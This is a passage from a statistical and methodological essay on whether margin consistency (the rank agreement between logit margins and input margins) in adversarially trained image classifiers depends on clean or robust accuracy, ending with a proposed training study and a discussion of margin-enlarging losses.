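The correlation between τ and clean accuracy is +0.84, with an interval of −0.15 to 0.99. For robust accuracy it is +0.03, and the interval covers almost every possible value. The first figure is weak evidence that losses which preserve clean accuracy also preserve margin consistency, because the clean accuracies span only 2.2 points and each has a sampling error of about 0.4 points on a test set of 10,000 images. Retraining with a different random seed could also change their order. Without the MART model, the correlation with clean accuracy drops to +0.61. Adding the three published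 ResNet-18s lowers it to +0.40 and raises the correlation with robust accuracy to +0.55, and both of those intervals include zero.

Comparing the WideResNet-28-10s is more informative. Five research teams each contributed one such network for CIFAR-10 and one for CIFAR-100, so the two lists share an architecture and, roughly, the same training recipes. On CIFAR-10, the two most accurate networks, both at about 92%, have the lowest τ (0.73 and 0.74), and the correlation is −0.82. On CIFAR-100, the same two recipes give the highest clean accuracy but tie for the highest τ (0.83), and the correlation is +0.75.

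Each of these correlations could easily have arisen by chance, since the intervals are −0.99 to 0.21 and −0.40 to 0.98. Even a strong correlation across five models is therefore weak evidence. A reader might conclude from the CIFAR-10 networks alone that more accurate WideResNets are harder to audit, and from the CIFAR-100 networks alone that they are easier to audit. But the relation may really depend on the dataset, in which case no single correlation would describe WideResNets in general, let alone all robust classifiers.

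### The ImageNet result

The two ImageNet correlations are the only ones in the main table whose intervals exclude zero. On ImageNet, the fitted line drops by about 0.07 in τ for every ten-point increase in clean accuracy. If this pattern is real, margin consistency gets worse as ImageNet models become more accurate, and the most accurate models would be the hardest for an operator to audit.

There are several reasons for caution:

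- The most accurate model, a vision transformer whose first layers are convolutional, is the only transformer hybrid in the group. It accounts for almost two-thirds of the sum that produces r = −0.93, and its low τ could be due to its architecture. The three transformers in the CIFAR lists have τ values of 0.71, 0.75 and 0.81, at or slightly below the averages of the other consistent models on the same datasets.
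- Without the hybrid, the correlation with clean accuracy is still −0.89, but the interval for the remaining four models runs from −0.998 to 0.50.
- The rank correlation of −0.80 is not unusual for five models. Of the 120 possible orders, 16 give a rank correlation at least that far from zero, so chance alone would produce one 13% of the time.
- The main table contains eight correlations. If all the true values were zero and the tests were independent, there would be about a one-in-three chance that at least one interval excluded zero.

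The measurements are also less certain. With only 1,000 images per model, the sampling error of each τ is about 0.01 if the two margins are roughly normally distributed. The hybrid's τ is lower than the others by far more than that, but the difference between 0.73 and 0.74 is too small to rank two models. A greater concern is that the attack may have overestimated input margins more unevenly on the hybrid than on the other models, which could have lowered its τ. For the CIFAR models, the logit margins at the reported boundary points provide a partial check on this, but Ngnawé and colleagues list no such values for ImageNet.

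The result also doesn't separate a correlation with clean accuracy from one with robust accuracy, because the two accuracies have a correlation of +0.95 across the five models and rank them in the same order.

Still, the pattern deserves attention because the four convolutional networks show it too, and ImageNet is closer to practical use than 32 × 32 images are. The absence of a visible relation on CIFAR may not carry over to ImageNet. Measuring τ for more of the robust ImageNet models on RobustBench, with more images and a second attack, would show whether the pattern persists.

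### Later measurements

More recent work adds little to these 47 models. In *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity*, Sabouri Rad, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to sorting microscope slides of lung tumours into five subtypes. They report Kendall correlations (τ) of 0.88 in training and 0.64 in validation. They also test three architectures, each with three combinations of loss functions, and the nine average accuracies range from 90.63% to 95.89%. A τ for each of the nine would have allowed a useful test, but the two reported correlations are for the framework as a whole and can't be matched with individual accuracies.

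Sabouri Rad and colleagues describe the two figures as the alignment between feature space and logit space, whereas τ compares the logit margin with the input's distance to the decision boundary. The equidistance results for CIFAR showed that the feature-space margin and the logit margin can agree closely in a model where neither tracks the input margin well. Still, the drop from training to validation suggests that such a correlation can look stronger on images the network was trained on.

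*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* covers more networks, 48 convolutional ones and 36 transformers, but addresses a different question, which is whether the stability of a network's output under perturbation helps to identify wrong answers once the margin is known. Adding two measures of stability to a model that already used the margin raised the AUROC by only 0.003 on average.

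In the convolutional networks, the distance that a perturbation moved the logits was almost unrelated to the margin (rank correlation −0.02). If the logits of all images move by similar amounts, the images whose predictions change will mostly be those with small margins, as happened here. This is a plausible reason for the logit margin to track vulnerability in many kinds of network. But whether a prediction changes under a given perturbation is much coarser information than the distance to the decision boundary, so these results don't provide a τ for each network to compare with its accuracy.

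### Combining the datasets

Each group contains few models, but pooling them to get a larger sample can be misleading. Across the 19 CIFAR-10 and 13 CIFAR-100 models in ℓ∞, the correlation between τ and clean accuracy is −0.47. The interval, −0.70 to −0.15, excludes zero, so the result looks statistically convincing. The correlation between τ and robust accuracy is −0.34.

Both are artefacts of mixing datasets. The CIFAR-10 models average 86.0% clean accuracy and a τ of 0.71, while the CIFAR-100 models average 63.3% and 0.82. A line fitted to all the models therefore slopes downwards, even though neither dataset shows a clear slope on its own. Clean accuracy is lower on CIFAR-100 because choosing among 100 classes is harder than choosing among ten. The correlation of −0.47 thus mainly reflects the difference between the two tasks, and it does not predict how τ changes when someone picks a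 more accurate model for either task. Subtracting each dataset's averages from its models before combining them weakens the correlation to −0.10, with an interval of −0.44 to 0.26.

A better way to use all the CIFAR data is to combine the correlations instead of the models. One converts each r to z, averages the z values with weights of n − 3 and converts the result back. Adding the ℓ2 group as well brings the total to 42 models:

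| Accuracy | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | Combined | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | −0.17 | +0.14 | +0.25 | +0.01 | −0.32 to 0.34 |
| Robust | +0.09 | 0.00 | +0.38 | +0.13 | −0.21 to 0.44 |

The combined intervals are much narrower than the separate ones, but probably too narrow. They assume that the 42 models are independent, although several teams contributed to more than one group and some contributed twice to the same group. They also assume that the true correlation is the same in all three groups, which the WideResNets give some reason to doubt. The intervals describe only the kind of robust network that researchers choose to publish, as does the correlation between the two accuracies.

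On CIFAR, a strong linear relation between τ and either accuracy is unlikely among models like these. A moderate correlation of around 0.3, positive or negative, remains possible, and a study would need about 85 models to have a good chance of detecting it. Ngnawé and colleagues can claim that their CIFAR models show no clear dependence of margin consistency on robust accuracy. Their statement that it "does not depend" on robust accuracy is stronger than 32 points in two plots can support, and the results for their five ImageNet models suggest that it does.

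## Designing a test that could settle the question

To find out whether τ depends on accuracy, researchers would need more networks than the published tables list, and they would have to train most of them for this test. They could reuse methods from large studies of similar questions.

### How many models

The power of a study is its chance of detecting a correlation of a given size. For 80% power with a 95% interval, the number of models needed to detect a correlation r is about

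n = 3 + ((1.96 + 0.84) / z)²

Here z is Fisher's transformation of r, as in the confidence intervals above. For r = 0.3, z is 0.31 and n is 85. The 19 CIFAR-10 models fall far short of that:

| True correlation | Models needed for 80% power | Chance of detection with 19 models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 783 | 7% |
| 0.2 | 194 | 13% |
| 0.3 | 85 | 24% |
| 0.5 | 29 | 59% |

To support a claim of independence, a study needs a confidence interval for the correlation that contains only negligible values. Failing to detect a correlation is not evidence of independence, because a small study will usually fail to detect one whether or not it exists. If correlations between −0.3 and 0.3 count as negligible and the true correlation is zero, a study needs about 113 models to have an 80% chance that the whole 95% interval falls inside those limits. With limits of −0.2 and 0.2, it needs about 259.

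The limits are a matter of judgement, but 0.3 is defensible. Among the 17 consistent CIFAR-10 models, a correlation of 0.3 would mean that τ changes by about 0.02 for every ten points of clean accuracy, which is too small to matter in practice.

### Which models

These numbers are calculated for independent models, but leaderboard models are not independent. The 19 CIFAR-10 models come from 13 sources, since Ngnawé and colleagues trained five of them and two other teams contributed two each. Eight of the 19 are ResNet-18s. Suppose 85 models came from 17 teams, five from each, and two models from the same team had a correlation of 0.7 in both accuracy and τ. A common approximation divides the sample size by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.7 × 0.7 = 2.96, so the 85 models would provide about as much information as 29 independent ones.

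Weakly robust models are also missing, as the lowest robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 list is 36.91%. A narrow range of accuracies makes a correlation look weaker. If the correlation over the full range is 0.5, a sample with half the spread in accuracy will show only about 0.28. It would be useful to add networks with perhaps 10% to 35% robust accuracy. Networks with no robustness at all wouldn't help because, as Ngnawé and colleagues point out, input margins may mean little in a network where every input is vulnerable.

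Clean and robust accuracy are also correlated at +0.87, which multiplies the variance of any estimate of their separate effects by 1/(1 − 0.87²), or about four. Separating the effects therefore takes about four times as many models than if the two were uncorrelated. Someone who trains the networks can avoid most of this increase by varying both the weight on robustness and the amount of training data. A heavier weight on robustness moves the two accuracies in opposite directions and more data moves them in the same direction, so their correlation across the networks can be close to zero.

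### Removing the part that accuracy explains

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) had to separate a classifier's accuracy from a related property, its robustness to images from a new source. They tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. To explain the difficulty, they describe a model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% on the new images and another whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. The second is still more accurate on the new images, but it loses 14 points while the first loses five.

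They fitted a line that predicts accuracy on the new images from ordinary test accuracy, using only the 78 models trained without any special method for robustness. A model's effective robustness is its actual accuracy on the new images minus the predicted accuracy. On ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, the line had an r² of 1.00 after rounding. After they subtracted the predicted accuracy, most methods for improving robustness showed no benefit on new datasets. Training on far more data was the main exception, but on ImageNetV2 it added only about two points at best, and one network trained on 300 million images was slightly below the line.

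The same calculation is possible for τ. A line fitted to the 17 consistent CIFAR-10 models predicts a τ of about 0.75 at the clean accuracy of either exception, so the exceptions are 0.47 and 0.32 below that prediction. But clean accuracy explains less than 1% of the variance in τ among those 17 models, so subtracting the prediction is nearly the same as subtracting their average τ. The method will become useful only if a larger study finds a clear relation between clean accuracy and τ.

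Taori and colleagues also warn that a model with a high remainder can still perform worse. On one set of video frames, adversarially trained networks were on average 6.7 points above the line, but the ResNet-50s among them were on average 8.5 points less accurate than their ordinary counterparts. A study of τ should therefore report both the remainder and the raw difference in τ from a comparable network.

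### Varying one training setting at a time

*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) examines which properties of a trained network predict its generalization gap, the difference between its accuracy on training and test images. The study used three values for each of seven settings, such as depth, learning rate and dropout. Training every combination on CIFAR-10 produced 3⁷ = 2,187 networks. With repeats and a second dataset, the total exceeded 10,000.

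A correlation across all 2,187 networks can be misleading because a single setting may cause most of it. Jiang and colleagues therefore sorted the networks into groups of three that differed in only one setting. For each of the seven settings, they calculated Kendall's rank correlation between the property and the gap within each group, then averaged it over the 729 groups. Their overall score is the mean of the seven averages. In their example, an imaginary property that ranks networks perfectly by depth and at random otherwise would have a rank correlation of 0.36 across all the networks, but an average of only 0.11 within groups.

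Their results for margins show why a near-zero overall correlation can't establish independence. When only depth varied, networks with smaller margins on the training images had larger gaps, with an average rank correlation of 0.76. When only dropout varied, networks with smaller margins had smaller gaps, with an average of −0.59. The rank correlation across all networks was 0.12, despite these two strong and opposite relations. The same could happen with τ if, for example, more training data raised both τ and accuracy while longer training raised accuracy and lowered τ.

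Averages within groups, like those of Jiang and colleagues, can also hide a measure's failures in particular conditions. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) tested 24 generalization measures and found none that was reliable under all the conditions it examined. A study of τ should therefore report the result for every setting as well as the mean.

Jiang and colleagues also checked how high a correlation they could expect. They ranked the networks by their true gap plus random noise with a standard deviation of two percentage points. Even this near-perfect predictor had a rank correlation of only 0.71 across all networks and 0.49 within groups, because many networks had such similar gaps that the noise changed their order. Small amounts of noise would probably also change the order of networks ranked by τ, since most published values are within 0.1 of one another.

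Even a strong correlation within groups wouldn't prove that accuracy affects τ, because the setting may change both. A shift in τ with no change in accuracy would be easier to interpret, because something other than accuracy must have caused it. *Position* (2025), a paper on the fragility of generalization measures, reports that modest changes to the optimizer or the stopping rule barely affect how well a network generalizes. Such changes could therefore be used to test whether τ shifts while accuracy stays the same.

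### The same approach with adversarially trained networks

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, came closest to the study needed for τ. They trained 1,344 networks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, varying eight settings, including architecture (three options), training method (ordinary training, standard adversarial training, TRADES or MART), the use of additional data and early stopping. They compared many properties of each network with its robust generalization gap (robust accuracy on training images minus robust accuracy on test images). The gaps ranged from 0 to 70 points.

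Averages within groups were very noisy. Kim and colleagues attribute this to how strongly the robust gap depends on the other settings. But part of the noise arises because they used only two values for some settings, such as the number of attack steps in training. This left only two networks in each of those groups, and a rank correlation between two networks can only be 1 or −1. Because of the noise, they also held one setting at a single value, calculated the correlation across all the networks that shared it, and repeated this for the setting's other values. This showed, for example, that one measure of decision boundary thickness predicts the gap well among networks that had standard adversarial training, but not across all training methods.

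For margins, they measured the average difference between class probabilities on the training images, both with and without an attack. The rank correlations across all 1,344 networks were:

| Probability margin on training images | With the robust generalization gap | With robust accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|
| Under attack | +0.79 | +0.60 |
| Without an attack | +0.24 | −0.14 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that enlarging margins beyond a certain point harms robust generalization. The right-hand column makes that conclusion less alarming, because networks with larger margins under attack had larger gaps but also tended to have higher robust accuracy on test images.

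The correlations also depended heavily on the choice of networks. Keeping only networks with a fairly low loss on attacked training images, which excludes the non-robust ones, raised the correlation between the unattacked margin and the gap from 0.24 to 0.63. Among networks with nearly equal losses under attack, the attacked margin's correlation with the gap fell from 0.79 to 0.13, so most of the original correlation reflected how closely each network had fitted the attacked training images.

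Training length had a particularly strong effect. Among networks that differed only in early stopping, those with larger unattacked margins tended to have lower robust accuracy on test images, with an average rank correlation of −0.56. Among networks that differed only in batch size, the average correlation was +0.11. A study that didn't vary training length could easily miss a relation like this.

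None of this reveals τ, which depends on the order of the margins within a network, not their average size. Kim and colleagues have released their code and trained networks, so someone could measure τ on those before training anything new. The RobustBench leaderboard is less suitable for comparisons within settings. Kim and colleagues examined more than 100 of its models and found that missing training details, such as whether a developer had used early stopping, prevented a deeper analysis.

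### A property that turned out to follow accuracy

Open-set recognition is the task of noticing that an image belongs to none of the classes a network was trained on. Researchers had mostly treated it as separate from accuracy and developed special methods for it. In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) found that more accurate classifiers tend to do it better. Across three methods and several standard datasets, accuracy had a correlation of 0.95 with the AUROC for telling known classes from unknown ones. The result could have gone the other way, because the most accurate classifiers might have been too closely fitted to the classes they know.

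That figure combines easy datasets, such as handwritten digits, with hard ones, so it could partly be an artefact of pooling, like the one from pooling CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The ImageNet results are better evidence because all the networks there classify the same 1,000 classes. Across different architectures, the correlation was 0.88 when the unknown classes resembled the known ones and 0.63 when they didn't. Among ResNets alone, these figures rose to 0.99 and 1.00. Mixing architectures had hidden an almost perfect correlation within one family, and it could do the same for τ.

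Vaze and colleagues took the simplest existing method for open-set recognition, which flags images with low confidence, and improved the network's ordinary accuracy with longer training, better data augmentation and label smoothing. They also measured confidence by the highest logit instead of the highest class probability. The improved method beat the best published methods on four of six benchmarks. When they gave the leading specialized method the same training improvements, it had almost no advantage over the simple one. Developers could therefore improve open-set recognition by making ordinary classifiers more accurate.

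Those experiments changed the training and observed both outcomes, so they are more convincing than a correlation across trained networks. No comparable experiment exists for τ.

### A protocol for τ

The following design combines these methods at a manageable size:

1. Use one architecture, a ResNet-18, and one dataset, CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255.
2. Choose four losses: standard adversarial training, TRADES, MART and one that directly enlarges the input margin, as in the two exceptions. Give each loss three balances between clean and robust accuracy, through its trade-off weight or, for standard adversarial training, the training budget.
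3. Combine these with three amounts of data (half the training set, all of it, and all of it plus generated images) and three training lengths. This gives 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 108 combinations.
4. Train each combination with three random seeds, for a total of 324 networks, about a quarter as many as Kim and colleagues trained.
5. Estimate the input margins of the same 1,000 test images in every network, once with FAB and once with a PGD search over budgets. Keep the smaller distance for each image and compute τ.
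6. Measure clean accuracy on the other 9,000 test images and robust accuracy on 2,000 of those with AutoAttack.

Using different images for τ and for accuracy prevents a few unusual images from affecting both and creating a false correlation. Every setting has at least three values, which avoids the two-network groups that made some of Kim and colleagues' averages noisy. Step 5 would take about 109 hours for FAB alone, at the speed Croce and Hein reported for FAB with 10 restarts. When one attack is not enough, Ngnawé and colleagues suggest adding the Carlini–Wagner attack, which also searches for the nearest adversarial image.

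The seeds make it possible to correct for noise in τ. Noise multiplies a correlation by √R, where R is the share of the variance in τ that comes from real differences between combinations. Suppose the real differences have a standard deviation of 0.03 and the variation between seeds has a standard deviation of 0.02. For single networks, R = 0.03²/(0.03² + 0.02²) = 0.69, so a true correlation of 0.30 would appear as 0.25. Averaging three seeds raises R to 0.87 and the apparent correlation to 0.28, and dividing by √R recovers 0.30. Noise in the accuracies needs the same correction, but that noise should be much smaller relative to the range of the accuracies.

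The analysis would then use the 108 averages to calculate the partial correlation between τ and each accuracy, holding the other accuracy constant. It would also calculate the average rank correlation between τ and each accuracy within groups whose members differ in only one setting. Each setting gives either 36 groups of three or 27 groups of four, so the average rank correlations would have a margin of error of about 0.2 from chance alone.

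The researchers should publish the rule for interpreting the results before measuring anything. They could reasonably call τ independent of accuracy, for practical purposes, if the 95% intervals for both partial correlations lie between −0.3 and 0.3 and the intervals for all the within-setting averages lie between −0.5 and 0.5. The second condition guards against strong relations that cancel out. If an interval extends past its limit, the result would count as dependence when the interval excludes zero and as inconclusive when it includes zero. Even if a true partial correlation is zero, its interval has only about a three-in-four chance of meeting the first condition, so the test may be inconclusive. Adding combinations would reduce that risk more than adding seeds.

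The rule should also require every result to be reported with and without the networks trained with the loss that enlarges the input margin. In the published data, one or two such networks were enough to change the sign of the correlation, so deciding whether to include them after seeing the results could produce either answer.

Testing a single architecture on small images would not settle the question for all robust classifiers. ImageNet is the most important dataset on which to repeat the experiment, because margin consistency and accuracy have a strong negative correlation across the five published ImageNet models that is absent on CIFAR. The repeat can use fewer combinations but should include at least one transformer. Each architecture and dataset needs its own analysis.

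## What a correlation would mean for robust training

An experiment like this could find that τ rises with accuracy, falls with it, or is unrelated to it. To act on a correlation, a developer would need to know its sign and whether accuracy itself affects τ or some training choice affects both.

### What each finding would imply

If τ rises with accuracy, more accurate networks will usually be easier to audit. Whether developers can rely on this depends on what causes the correlation. Suppose that networks trained with loss P have 80% clean accuracy and a τ of 0.70, and that networks trained with loss Q have 85% and 0.80. The correlation across these networks is strongly positive, but it comes entirely from the loss. A developer who keeps loss P and reaches 85% by adding data may still have a τ of 0.70. The five ResNet-18s that Ngnawé and colleagues trained differ only in their loss, so the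 loss could also explain their positive correlation between τ and clean accuracy, even if a larger sample confirmed it.

Training length could be another shared cause. *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (Hameed and Buesser, 2022) describes how robust accuracy falls when adversarial training goes on too long. If very long training also lowers τ, networks stopped at different times will show a positive correlation between τ and robust accuracy. Stopping earlier would then improve both, but raising robust accuracy in some other way might not raise τ.

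If τ falls as accuracy rises, as it does among the five ImageNet models, the logit margin is a worse guide for more accurate networks. Here too, the two could have a shared cause, such as a limit on how quickly the logits can change. That limit might keep the ratio between the two margins similar across images, which would raise τ. But Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) note in *MMA Training* that imposing such a limit on the whole network often harms accuracy. Networks with stricter limits would then have a higher τ and lower accuracy. A developer could still improve accuracy with more data without changing the limit, and perhaps without changing τ.

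If there is no association, a developer can't infer τ from accuracy and has to measure it in every trained network. This is practical for small images, since FAB with 10 restarts takes about 20 minutes for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Skipping the measurement is risky, because the most accurate of the 19 CIFAR-10 models has the second-lowest τ. If τ is too low, the developer can change the training or add a separate score for vulnerability.

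Two networks with unusual training have very low τ, which suggests that training affects τ even if τ does not correlate with accuracy.

### Two losses that enlarge the input margin

The CIFAR-10 network with a τ of 0.28 comes from Ding and colleagues. (One of Ngnawé and colleagues' tables credits it to Wu and colleagues, but their text and another table name Ding and colleagues.) Their method, Max-Margin Adversarial (MMA) training, starts from an objection to ordinary adversarial training, which uses the same perturbation budget for every image. An image of a clear, typical ship may tolerate a larger perturbation than an ambiguous one. MMA training therefore works with each image's own input margin:

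min over θ of [ Σ over correctly classified x of max(0, d_max − d_in(x)) + β · Σ over misclassified x of L(θ, x, y) ]

The first sum penalises only the correctly classified images whose input margin is below a chosen distance d_max. The second sum is an ordinary loss on misclassified images, weighted by β.

It is difficult to calculate how a change in the weights changes the input margin, because the margin is itself the result of a search. Ding and colleagues proved that, under some smoothness conditions, the gradient of the input margin is proportional to the gradient of the loss at the nearest boundary point. Lowering the loss at that point therefore pushes the boundary away from the image. In practice, they run PGD with an initial budget, search along the resulting direction for the point where the decision changes, and train the network on that point with the cross-entropy loss.

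The network with a τ of 0.43 comes from Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*. They first examined how one step of ordinary adversarial training changes the input margins of the images it trains on. They used a ResNet-18 at two stages, with robust accuracies of 0% and 42%. At both stages, the boundary moved closer to about 29% of the images that were within 8/255 of it, although the step was meant to protect them.

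Their method, Dynamics-Aware Robust Training (DyART), gives each correctly classified image a cost that depends on its input margin R:

h(R) = exp(−αR)/α if R < r₀, and 0 otherwise

The cost falls fastest with increasing R when R is small, so training prioritizes the most fragile images. A larger α strengthens this priority. For example, with α = 100 and pixel values from 0 to 1, increasing R lowers the cost 4.8 times as fast for an image at R = 2/255 as for one at R = 6/255. Images with R above r₀ have no cost, as do images with margins above d_max in MMA training.

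To minimise this loss, Xu and colleagues derived a formula for how fast the boundary moves away from an image. The speed is the rate at which training raises the correct class's logit margin at the nearest boundary point, divided by how steeply that margin changes with the input there. For example, if an update raises the margin at that point by 0.1, and the margin changes by 0.5 for each 1/255 of perturbation, the boundary moves by 0.2/255.

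Finding the nearest boundary point with FAB is too slow to do during training. With 10 restarts at Croce and Hein's speed, one pass through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images would take about 17 hours. DyART therefore uses a soft margin, a lower bound on the input margin that takes less computation.

### Whether these losses could break the ranking

The lower τ may arise because both methods concentrate on the decision boundary and do little to control the logit margin at the original image. This explanation is more plausible than larger input margins, since enlarging the margins does not by itself change their order.

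In this two-class example, the logit margin falls at a constant rate (the slope) as an attack moves an image towards the boundary. Image A has an input margin of 2/255 and image B has one of 10/255. The table shows the cross-entropy loss for two slopes, first after an attack that always moves the image by 8/255, as in ordinary adversarial training, and then at the image's own boundary point, as in MMA training.

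| Image | Input margin (1/255) | Fall in logit margin per 1/255 | Logit margin | Loss after an attack of 8/255 | Loss at the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 3.05 | 0.69 |
| A, steeper | 2 | 1 | 2 | 6.00 | 0.69 |
| B | 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| B, steeper | 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.13 | 0.69 |

Under ordinary adversarial training, a steeper slope lowers the loss for B, which is farther than 8/255 from the boundary, and raises it for A, which is closer. It therefore favours a large logit margin for B and a small one for A, as margin consistency requires. At the boundary, the loss is ln 2 = 0.69 for any slope, so MMA training could leave A with a steep slope and B with a shallow one. If A's slope were 3 and B's 0.5, their logit margins would be 6 and 5, in the wrong order.

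The same holds for any loss that depends only on true input margins, because rescaling the logits image by image leaves those margins unchanged. Both methods use softened versions of the margin, though, so the scale of the logits still affects them somewhat. In MMA training on ten classes, the search stops where the correct class has half the probability. Its logit margin at that point can range from 0 to ln 9 ≈ 2.2, depending on how the other nine classes split the remaining half.

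If this mechanism is right, MMA training should lower τ whatever the norm, and a second MMA network partly tests this. It has the same architecture, a WideResNet-28-4, but was trained and tested with ℓ2 perturbations. Its τ is 0.66, and catching 95% of the vulnerable inputs means wrongly flagging 22% of the safe ones, compared with 83% for the ℓ∞ network. So neither the loss nor the architecture is enough to destroy margin consistency.

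The ℓ2 network still has the lowest τ of the ten in its group; the other nine average 0.75. If MMA training had no effect, this network would come last one time in ten by chance. The MMA loss may therefore lower τ modestly in general, and something specific to the ℓ∞ network may cause the rest of that network's shortfall. One possible reason is that the stronger version of the proof behind MMA training requires a smooth norm. The ℓ∞ norm is not smooth, because it counts only the largest change to any pixel value. Ding and colleagues cover this case with a weaker result, which guarantees that some change in the weights enlarges the margin.

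The measured input margins could also be wrong. Ngnawé and colleagues' list of logit margins at FAB's boundary points leaves out only these two networks, so readers can't tell from the published figures whether FAB stopped close to the boundary on them. Running a second attack would be an easy check, and it should come before trying to explain the two low values by the training loss.

If further measurements confirm the low values of τ, the mechanism can be tested. Dividing each image's logit margin by its input margin gives the average slope between the image and the decision boundary. This slope should vary much more between images in the two exceptions than in the other networks. Adding an ordinary attack at a fixed distance to the MMA loss should then reduce this variation and raise τ. Measuring τ for the method of Wang and colleagues would also be useful, because it weakens the attack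 on images near the boundary but does not move every image to its own boundary point. A normal τ there would suggest that varying the perturbation size does not by itself lower τ.

### A method that keeps margins from growing too much

Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli's helper-based adversarial training (2021) has nearly the opposite aim. It uses extra "helper" examples to reduce what they consider excessive growth of the input margin in the directions that attacks take. *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) also reports that adversarially trained networks enlarge these margins too much, and that this partly explains their loss of clean accuracy. Hameed and Buesser use related helper examples and report higher clean accuracy without a loss of robust accuracy.

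Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli's CIFAR-100 network has a τ of 0.85, tied for the highest in its group, and their ℓ2 network for CIFAR-10 has the highest τ in its group, at 0.80. It would be easy to conclude that enlarging margins lowers τ and restraining them raises it. But networks from Rebuffi and colleagues with the same architecture do about as well without this method:

| Network (PreActResNet-18) | τ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | FPR@95 |
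|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, helper-based | 0.85 | 61.50% | 28.88% | 12.4% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, Rebuffi and colleagues | 0.85 | 56.87% | 28.50% | 13.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, helper-based | 0.80 | 90.57% | 76.15% | 5.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, Rebuffi and colleagues | 0.79 | 90.33% | 75.86% | 7.0% |

There is little sign here that helper examples raise τ. In the CIFAR-100 pair, the helper-based network has 4.6 points more clean accuracy at almost the same robust accuracy, and its τ is no lower. Among the CIFAR-10 models in ℓ∞, higher clean accuracy at equal robust accuracy went with a lower τ, so the CIFAR-100 pair is evidence that this pattern is not general. However, it is only one pair, and the two recipes may differ in other ways.

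### Networks that preserve distances

Margin consistency may have a more general explanation in how well a network's features preserve distances. If x′ is the nearest boundary point to an image x, and h maps images to features, Ngnawé and colleagues' hypothesis, which they call local isometry, is that

‖x − x′‖ = κ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖

with the same κ for every image. If h(x′) is also the nearest boundary point to h(x) in feature space, then the input margin is κ times the feature-space margin, and both put all images in the same order. With equidistant weight vectors, the logit margin gives that order too.

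The factor κ doesn't have to be exactly constant. Suppose two images have input margins of 4/255 and 6/255. If κ is 2 for both, their distances in feature space are 2/255 and 3/255, which preserves the order. If κ is 2 for the first and 4 for the second, the distances are 2/255 and 1.5/255, which reverses it. When one image is 1.5 times as far from the boundary as another, the order reverses only if its κ is more than 1.5 times as large. Small variations in κ therefore don't affect the order of images with very different margins, but they can reverse the order of images with similar margins. This would explain why the logit margin separates vulnerable from safe inputs better than it ranks inputs within either group.

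Ngnawé and colleagues found that the distance an image's features move correlates with each of the two margins. A local isometry would produce these correlations, but a weaker relation could too, and they say only that the correlations may be due to isometry. A ResNet-18 reduces the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image to 512 features, so the map can't preserve every distance. Some boundary points in feature space may be close to h(x) even though no image near x maps to them. The logit margin would then be small even though the image is far from the boundary.

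The two exceptions offer the best test of the hypothesis. FAB already finds x′ when it measures the input margin, so one more forward pass on x′ gives κ for each image. If κ varies much more between images in the exceptions than in the other networks, that would support the hypothesis. If κ varies by similar amounts, something else must explain the exceptions, perhaps that the nearest boundary points differ between pixel space and feature space.

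The hypothesis also suggests a way to train for margin consistency. Calculating κ for every training image would be too slow, but one backward pass gives the slope of the logit margin at an image. A loss could penalise differences in this slope between images. The definition of τ does not imply that such a penalty must reduce accuracy, although it might in practice. The penalty could also fail if the slope at an image does not reliably predict the slope between the image and the decision boundary.

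### Very long training

Ngnawé and colleagues base their warning about neural collapse on Papyan and colleagues (2020). Papyan and colleagues found that as each class's features gather around their average, the class averages spread out until they are equally far apart.

In complete collapse, every image of a class has the same features and therefore the same logits. With ten classes, the cosine between any two class averages is −1/9. If we ignore the constant terms, an image's own class has some logit c and the other nine classes have −c/9, so every image in every class has a logit margin of 10c/9. These identical margins contain no information about the input margins. The weight vectors are also equidistant, so a network can meet the equidistance assumption perfectly while its logit margins are useless for detecting vulnerable inputs.

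Real networks don't collapse completely. Ngnawé and colleagues point out that an image's remaining distance from its class average holds the information about its input margin. Shrinking all these distances by the same factor would leave τ unchanged, because τ depends only on order. Collapse is harmful if it shrinks them unevenly, or so much that irrelevant differences between images outweigh the relevant ones. Collapse is also likely to be weaker on test images than on the training images the network has fitted.

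Ngnawé and colleagues did not test this directly, because they measured each network only in its final state. Saving a network at regular intervals during one long training run and measuring τ each time would show whether τ drops and, if so, whether it drops before or after robust accuracy starts to fall. If τ drops first, stopping at the highest robust accuracy would be too late to preserve τ.

### Restoring the order after training

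Even if τ and accuracy had a strong negative correlation, developers would not have to choose between them. They can add a separate vulnerability score to a finished network, as Ngnawé and colleagues did for the two exceptions with a learned pseudo-margin. Ngnawé and colleagues estimated the input margins of 5,000 random training images and kept 1,000 of these for validation. They trained a small network with five layers of 512 units to predict the input margin from the classifier's features, with squared error as the loss. This does not change the classifier, so its decisions and both of its accuracies stay the same.

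| Network and score | τ | Share of pairs in the wrong order | AUROC | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMA, logit margin | 0.28 | 36% | 67.5% | 82.6% |
| MMA, pseudo-margin | 0.57 | 22% | 88.5% | 51.1% |
| DyART, logit margin | 0.43 | 29% | 83.3% | 83.4% |
| DyART, pseudo-margin | 0.62 | 19% | 93.7% | 33.0% |

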